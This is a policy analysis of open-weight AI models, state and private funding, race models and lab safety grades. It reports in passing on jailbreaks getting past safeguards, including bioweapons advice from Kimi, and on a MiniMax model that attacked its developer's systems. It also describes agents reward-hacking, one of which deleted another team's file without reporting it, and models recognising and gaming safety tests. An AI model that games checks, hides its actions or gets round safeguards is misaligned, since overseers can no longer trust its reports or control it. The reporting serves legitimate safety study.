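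Few people can run the biggest open models themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,200 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Just loading the model would take at least 15 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most users therefore rely on a cloud company to host it, but they can choose among several.

### Who publishes, and who uses the models

The United States has released more open models than China, though China is catching up. Epoch AI's database listed 337 open Chinese models by the end of 2025, up from 32 in 2022, and 622 open American ones, up from 213. Open models have outnumbered closed ones in China since 2023, but never have in the United States. A Chinese government count of 1,509 open models is much higher, possibly because it includes adapted versions of existing models.

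Luong reports that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models with more than three billion parameters were Chinese. Developers had also published over 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Downloads are a rough measure of use because one company's servers may download the same file many times. The most downloaded model in that period was a small ByteDance model that captions videos. At the end of November 2026, a Yicai headline put weekly use of Chinese models at nine times that of foreign ones. Such counts usually come from marketplaces like OpenRouter, so they exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

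Luong also cites a rough estimate by Martin Casado, a venture capitalist at Andreessen Horowitz, that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the start-ups using open models, which are perhaps 20 to 30% of all start-ups. That would put the overall share at 16 to 24%.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. ByteDance has published smaller models but not its strongest Doubao ones. In August 2026, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November, it released its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba had also kept its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed before it promised to publish Qwen3.8-Max, so its latest choice may not be permanent.

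A company may close a model to charge more for it. Alibaba's AI lab and Qwen apps were losing billions of yuan a quarter, which gave the company a reason to try. But it priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, 25% less than it had charged overseas users for Qwen3.8-Max. If Alibaba hoped to raise prices, competition has prevented it so far.

American companies publish models as well, but usually not their strongest. OpenAI released the weights of two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Google publishes its small Gemma models. Nvidia has a reason to go further, because it can sell more chips when more companies run their own models.

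### Does state backing make Chinese labs open?

Chinese policy has favoured open-source technology for years. The national AI plan of 2017 encouraged it, as did the five-year plan of 2021 and the "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy. Governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have spent millions on open-source AI. Luong notes that the number of open Chinese models rose along with this support.

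The 2017 plan predates modern language models, so it can't by itself explain why Chinese labs began publishing them in large numbers six years later. Baidu also kept its main models closed until 2025, even though the plan was in place throughout. Its founder, Robin Li, had argued that closed models would perform better and cost less to use. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's openly published R1 model became famous, Baidu promised to publish Ernie 4.5, and did so in June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing the best models could help adoption.

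Another reason policy documents are weak evidence is that labs do not always follow them. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models, on the grounds that they could become global standards, but the leading American labs still kept their best models closed.

The state's investments don't show a consistent preference for openness either. The National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish their weights, but also in Kling AI, which sells access to closed video models. DeepSeek has tightened its rules for publishing since it took state money, though nothing suggests the state investors asked for this. No published account of the investment in DeepSeek mentions a requirement to release models, but the company has not disclosed the full terms.

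The government's permission still matters. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently considered the risk acceptable. A lab may also publish more confidently when the country's leaders praise openness.

### The "two loops"

Luong gives the best explanation of why the Chinese government would want open models. In her view, such models create two feedback loops that strengthen each other.

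When a lab publishes a model, other developers adapt it and describe what they learned, and labs use those lessons in their next models. For example, DeepSeek trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the output of its own R1 model, and ByteDance built its captioning model from another version of Qwen. Neither company had to pay to repeat Qwen's original training.

In the second loop, free models make it cheaper for manufacturers to adopt AI, and the machines that use it produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. That data can improve the next model, which more factories then adopt. In one Guangdong factory, AI that used camera data improved quality inspection, reduced equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year.

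Luong argues that American chip controls do little to slow the second loop, because factories can often use small models. She cites Nvidia researchers who think such models can handle most of the routine work in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of large ones.

Publishing a model's weights can spread the model more widely but leave its developer with less data. A lab that sells access through its own servers sees what customers ask and may be able to learn from it. A factory that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send anything back to the lab.

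Some companies close the gap by sharing data voluntarily. The robot makers AgiBot and Fourier, for example, have published training datasets. Chinese accounting rules also let companies record data as an asset, which may encourage them to collect and sell it. But Luong acknowledges that privacy law restricts sharing, and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered".

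Foreign factories can download the same weights, so any advantage for China would have to come from its huge manufacturing industry. The evidence for the software loop is better because the adapted models are public. Both loops give the government a reason to approve of open models, but neither is evidence that the government persuaded the labs to publish them. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or adapted to a shortage of chips.

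### Why a lab that is behind gives its model away

Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens to run, and its developer charges $4 to recover the cost of training. If the developer publishes the weights, a cloud company that paid nothing for the training can offer the same model for $1.50. A leading lab would lose much of its income, but a lab whose closed model would attract few customers has far less to lose and benefits from publishing in several ways.

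Publishing a model gets a lab attention. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication Waves in July 2024 that closed models gave their owners only a temporary advantage, because competitors would catch up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage lay in its staff and what they learned, and that publishing their work helped attract talented people. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business. Liang said this almost two years before DeepSeek sold any shares to the state, though founders have reason to present their choices as generous.

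A lab that publishes its model also gets outside help. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot AI, wrote that within a day of Kimi K2's release in July 2025, other developers had produced versions that ran on different computers. He said Moonshot had also wanted to build its reputation, and that publishing forced it to meet a higher standard because it couldn't hide a weak model behind a polished app.

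Publishing a model can win customers who would never send their data to a Chinese company, because they can run it on their own servers. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for its customer service agent.

Publishing a model also lets other companies run it when the lab doesn't have enough chips. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing them could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers.

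Moonshot doesn't automatically earn anything when another company hosts its model. For Kimi K2, it asked only that very large commercial users display the model's name. But being well known can bring in money indirectly. MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open models, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. Some users will also pay the original developer for faster service or a newer model.

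These reasons weaken as a lab catches up. A lab with a leading model and enough chips could charge for access, and publishing its weights would help its competitors. If Chinese labs publish their models for commercial reasons, the most successful ones should eventually publish less, whoever owns their shares.

### Meta's change of course

Meta was the main American exception for several years. It began sharing its Llama models with researchers in February 2023 and allowed most commercial use from that July. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so it gave up less revenue by publishing them than a company like OpenAI would. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology the way Meta's apps depended on Apple's phones.

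Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That July, as Meta was spending heavily to recruit a new research team, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By the end of the year, according to reports that Luong cites, Meta was considering keeping its next flagship model closed. In April 2026, it released the new team's first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, but said it hoped to publish later versions.

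Meta's money still came mainly from advertising, so the source of its funding can't explain why it became less willing to publish its models. Its costs and plans had changed far more, and its planned spending on data centres made it harder to justify giving the resulting models to competitors. Zuckerberg also cited safety, and Meta's published reasons don't show how much each factor mattered.

### American public money for open models

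The US government has directly funded open models, though on a small scale. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, promised $75 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Nvidia promised another $77 million for the same project. The institute is to build models for scientists and publish the models' weights, training data and code.

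When a model is published with its training data, researchers can check whether the data included the answers to a test, or trace an error to it. They can't do either with DeepSeek's weights alone. The American public grant produced more openness than Chinese state investors got from DeepSeek because openness was the purpose of the grant. South Korea similarly gave teams in its contest credit for promising to let other companies use their models. A government that wants open models can make publication a condition of its funding without owning any shares.

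The $152 million grant is small compared with what frontier labs spend, and would have paid for less than three and a half days of OpenAI's computing in 2025. The institute can produce useful models for science on that budget, but they won't replace the large open models that Meta used to supply.

### What publication makes possible, and what it makes irreversible

DeepSeek defends publishing its models partly by arguing that outsiders can inspect them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A researcher with the weights can examine the calculations inside a model, run the same test thousands of times and keep a copy that the developer can't quietly alter. With a closed model, the researcher sees only the answers the lab's servers send, and the lab can withdraw access. DeepSeek also argues that open models help society defend itself, for example against hackers.

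A lab that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies people have made. If it later discovers that the model helps users make weapons, it can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. With a closed model, the lab could block those requests for everyone the same day. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) points out that published weights also don't include the filters a lab runs on its own servers. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing requests.

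The danger of publishing a model depends on what people can already download. If a new model is weaker than an existing open one, a criminal gains little from it. DeepSeek included this idea in the policy it published on 3 December 2026. The company will compare each new model with others in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

| Level | The new model's ability in an area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
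|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the best closed ones | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the best closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek will test the weights without the filters that run on its servers, and will approve their publication separately from its online service. The committee has at least seven members from inside the company and can invite outside experts.

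The standard will change as other labs publish their models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 would be at L2. If another lab then published a model that scored 75, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1, although its abilities had not changed. This makes sense for a single release, since a more dangerous model is already public. But if several labs followed such a policy, one careless release would relax the rules for all of them.

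In December 2026, MiniMax said it had restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model, which had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's own systems during testing. It will offer those abilities to a limited number of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*.

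### What Beijing might restrict

In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for open source and for AI that remained secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of political dissent will make it restrict open models, because running the best ones can take millions of dollars of equipment and the authorities already check people's identities and monitor what they post online. He thinks Beijing is more likely to act if an open model threatens Chinese computer systems.

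Chinese officials also worry about giving valuable technology away. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of regulation: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or foreign use for the most sensitive models.

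The rules the ministries proposed on 16 October were milder. They would add 23 AI technologies, including large models, to China's export control list. Models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would need a licence. Selling foreigners access through an app or programming interface would not count as an export of technology.

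Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that open-source releases would get licences almost automatically. The account also reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could publish models and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The consultation ended on 15 November.

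If the government adopts the draft, a lab will need to do little more than some paperwork to publish a model. But officials will know about each release and have a procedure they can tighten later. They would have a strong reason to tighten it if a Chinese lab overtook its American competitors, since publishing that lab's model would let everyone else catch up.

### What Washington can restrict

The US government can withdraw a closed model more easily than an open one. When it applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off worldwide. If the models had been published, no such order could have removed the copies on other people's computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only if they target the right points in the supply chain.

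The testing framework that the White House showed AI companies in August nevertheless left out American open-weight models. It asked developers to submit only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American press reports. The exemption is reasonable while American open models are well behind closed ones. If one caught up, it would escape review even though, unlike a closed model, it couldn't be withdrawn after release. People familiar with the framework said open models might face review if their abilities improved sharply.

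Washington has so far tried to discourage the use of Chinese models rather than ban them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the department had not listed the labs over their alleged copying of American models. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

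In November officials discussed requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the plan as a way to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the plan had. Under the plan, Airbnb could keep using Qwen if it disclosed this publicly. If it wanted to switch and still run the model itself, it would need an American open model that worked as well at a similar cost.

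## How funding affects safety

Under DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, the safeguards a model needs before publication depend on what other labs have already released. Competition can also affect a lab's precautions much earlier, when the lab decides whether to train a model yet or how long to test it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this effect.

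### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is how quickly it could build the AI without precautions. Each team also chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

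Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own to just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to the follower, because its AI would have only about a 30% chance of working. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 1 minus its enmity. At enmity 0.5, that is also worth 0.3, so the follower has no reason to overtake.

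In general, the follower stays behind if the leader's safety minus its lead is no more than the leader's safety times (1 − enmity). This simplifies to:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3, the leader can therefore afford safety of 0.6 at enmity 0.5, but only 0.3 at enmity 1.

More teams make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every team knows them all, the model's formula gives these chances of disaster:

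| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

State backing could raise or lower the risk. A government may see a foreign lab's success as a national defeat, which increases hostility between teams. It may also merge its country's labs into one project, which reduces the number of teams. If state backing turned five moderately hostile teams into two completely hostile ones, the risk would stay at 67%.

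So far, Chinese state money hasn't reduced the number of teams. The National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which compete with each other. American private investors have done more to concentrate money in a few labs.

Hostility between countries can also influence market-funded labs. Anthropic is mainly market-funded, but its chief executive argues against a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

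### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity toward its rivals and that the race is decided at once. Real labs may feel differently about domestic and foreign competitors, and they can change their precautions as they learn more. They also assume that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. A lab that expected to bear more of the harm, for example through lawsuits, would have more reason to be careful.

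The teams in the model also earn nothing until one of them wins, but real labs sell AI systems along the way, and some customers pay more for reliable ones. A government can require every lab in its country to take precautions, so that no lab falls behind a domestic rival by taking them.

Rivals also depend on each other in ways the model omits. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, because the Chinese labs would have less capable models to copy and fewer methods to steal. If so, a leader that slows down would lose less of its lead than the model predicts.

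Unexpectedly, more information about capabilities can also increase the risk in the model. With two completely hostile teams and the same spread of capabilities, the risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, but 67% if everyone knows them all. Labs can see from public benchmarks and stock-market filings how close their rivals are, so these disclosures could make the race more dangerous. But secrecy has drawbacks too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that it would also make the United States and China less able to cooperate on safety research.

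Later models differ on whether countries can avoid a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race no matter how large the possible catastrophe, because a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't remove the danger by holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### How outside experts grade the labs

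The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the broadest comparison of labs' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. The experts used public documents and a voluntary company survey. The scores below are averages of their grades, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

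| Company | Main sources of money before June 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own advertising profits | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Private and state investors, then the stock market | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | 0.98 | 0.87 |
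| xAI | Investors, then its parent SpaceX | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Mostly private investors | not graded | 0.33 |

The five American companies averaged 1.78 in July and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about 1. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI was twice as large, although both relied on private investors and operated under American law. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, both funded largely by advertising, were 0.69 apart.

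The Chinese scores aren't evidence that state shareholders make a lab less safe either. DeepSeek scored lowest of the Chinese labs, based on evidence up to 3 June, before it registered its first outside investors. Z.ai, which had raised money from state-backed investors in several cities, scored highest, though only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba. The institute called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

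The index rewards publication, so a company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private will score badly. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for slower AI development, and some of the experts have publicly called for stronger controls. These positions may make the grades harsher overall, but they don't obviously favour one country or type of funder.

Chinese labs publish very little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

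The percentage may make the labs look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts every release equally. A company that published tests of its flagship but not of 19 small versions would score 5%. Even so, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, had promised in December 2024 to test their models for risks and be more open about safety. A government-backed industry alliance organised the pledge but had no power to enforce it.

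### Political content and severe harm

Chinese law requires some testing. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess any public chatbot capable of influencing opinion and register it with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for the assessment to cover, including incitement to subversion, damage to national unity, discrimination and the leaking of business secrets.

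Under the standard, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and testers draw at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The last requirement stops companies from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

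These pass marks may suit a rule about political speech, where the government mainly wants to limit how often people see forbidden material. They are far too low for requests about weapons, because one correct answer could be enough. If a model refuses 95% of these requests and each attempt is independent, someone who asks in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting an answer.

A model can therefore have strict political controls but weak safeguards against severe harm. In September 2025, the US testing centre CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as the American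 models.

DeepSeek had no state shareholders at the time, so its funding can't explain the political bias or the weak safeguards. Chinese law probably explains much of the bias. The weak safeguards suggest that the law had put less pressure on DeepSeek to prevent other kinds of misuse.

A year later, researchers got past the safety limits of Moonshot's Kimi and obtained advice on biological weapons, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026).

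Part of the problem comes from publishing the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that open models are easier to manipulate wherever they come from. In a public contest in November 2026, attackers succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open American model from Nvidia. They broke its safeguards in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for one of OpenAI's closed models.

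Public money can also pay for work on preventing severe harm. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested Chinese and American models against the framework and found that none had crossed the red lines.

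Concordia AI's 2025 report on the state of AI safety in China found that Chinese research on the safety of advanced models had more than doubled in a year. Much of this research comes from universities and public institutes. The companies that release China's leading models don't have to use it, and neither their private nor their state investors appear to have required them to.

### How often models cheat

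A lab's documents may not show how its models behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures behaviour directly. Its test questions are private so that developers can't train on them.

One of Gray Swan's tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

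| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven best results. But Google funded all three Gemini models, and the worst of them cheated almost eight times as often as the best. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older and cheaper model, so Google's training methods and the models' abilities may explain more of the difference than its finances do.

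Cheating on these ordinary tasks does little damage, but the concern is that the same habit would do more where the stakes are higher. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes a line to this effect.

The tracker also measures how often safeguards fail when people ask for help with weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 2.9% of attempts involving biological weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon's failed in 6.2%. OpenAI ranked below Anthropic in the index but had the most honest agent in this test, so labs with better documents don't always have better-behaved agents.

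Safety tests become less reliable when models recognise them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Because this happened in both countries, the models' growing abilities are a more likely cause than their source of funding.

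### Anthropic delays its next model

A lab's willingness to give up money or time is better evidence of its priorities than its published promises. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

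According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision to pause pretraining. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights.

If the delay pushes back the model's release by the same six weeks, it could cost Anthropic up to about $2.5 billion in revenue, assuming the model would have produced as much growth as the company saw in the third quarter. That is about 2% of what Anthropic raised in November. The effect on its competitive position could matter more. Amodei wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead.

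The delay fits the race model, in which a leader can use its lead to work on safety. It also shows how private money can help, because a lab with large reserves can afford to wait. But Anthropic had such reserves before it listed, and the delay began in November, so it may have made the decision before selling the shares. Its voting structure also gives outside investors little power to object.

A well-funded lab isn't necessarily cautious. xAI received part of the record venture funding of early 2026, but that summer the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

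Critics doubt that the six-week delay will achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use those improvements when training begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

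The group was more positive about another of Amodei's commitments. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Lifland: AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: AI can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
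| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The Lifland figures in the second row cover waits of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it isn't an independent check. In these forecasts, a short wait can cause a longer delay because it applies to each new model. But research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day rule falls far short of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

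The delay's value also depends on more than its length. If better security stops someone from stealing the model's weights, six weeks could prevent irreversible harm. Amodei says Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. That pause could cost more than the training delay because it postpones sales.

### Promises that depend on rivals

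Anthropic made these commitments after weakening an earlier one. The summer index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some now made pausing conditional on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have established a lasting alternative.

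In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI has since echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails.

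Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and says that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, so Amodei is well placed to notice such a pattern, but he also has a motive to believe in it. The index offers little support for it. Companies that were copying Anthropic's practices should have been catching up with Anthropic, but of the eight companies graded in both December and July, only Meta improved. The indicators changed between the two editions, so small differences mean little.

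Lifland argues that the risk can't become very small without an agreement with China, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Amodei supports international coordination but considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

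### Can a government test labs fairly?

Governments could solve part of the race problem by holding every lab to the same standard. Amodei proposes letting them block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a process that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Stanford HAI reports that government-backed safety institutes have spread to more countries. But a government may also own shares in the labs it tests, or buy their products.

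In the United States, CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also manages the government's Intel shares and ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models. If the government also accepted OpenAI's offer of shares, a bad CAISI test result could cost the government money.

A customer can also be too harsh. One court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

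CAISI's record is better than these conflicts might suggest. In late 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and published the results. Its best-known reports since then cover Chinese models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 DeepSeek results as proof that American AI dominated, which gave readers reason to suspect a political purpose.

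But when CAISI later estimated how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed American models, its estimate was close to that of the British institute, whose government has less at stake in the contest.

Bias could enter more easily through what the government chooses to test and publish. The White House has kept its framework for evaluating frontier models private, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*.

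China has similar conflicts. The internet regulator, which registers chatbots, and the industry ministry each helped set up a state fund that buys shares in AI companies.

China's official testing is also less focused on severe harm. In July 2026 the authorities began building a safety benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both trains and tests models.

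Some Chinese experts take part in independent assessments. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was on the panel that gave DeepSeek a failing grade, though the panel kept its members' individual grades confidential.

A government can reduce these conflicts by assigning testing to an agency that neither invests in labs nor buys from them, and having it publish its methods in advance. It can also invite another country's institute to repeat the tests. CAISI and the British institute did this when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, but neither government has a financial reason to protect Moonshot. A joint test of a lab that the US government partly owned would be a more useful check.

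### Separating funding from other causes

A safety framework sets out which dangers a lab will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. All five labs were American and had plenty of private money, so differences in leadership, rather than nationality or funding, probably explain much of the delay.

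DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026, 39 months after Anthropic. Weaker abilities can't explain that gap, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese labs do have less reason to prepare for dangers that their models can't yet cause, and MiniMax restricted its M4 model after discovering how well it could hack.

Voluntary promises had mixed results under every kind of funding. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. G42, which has close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers, did so. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that two other signatories still had no full framework: Z.ai, which had state investors, and Mistral, which was mainly market-funded.

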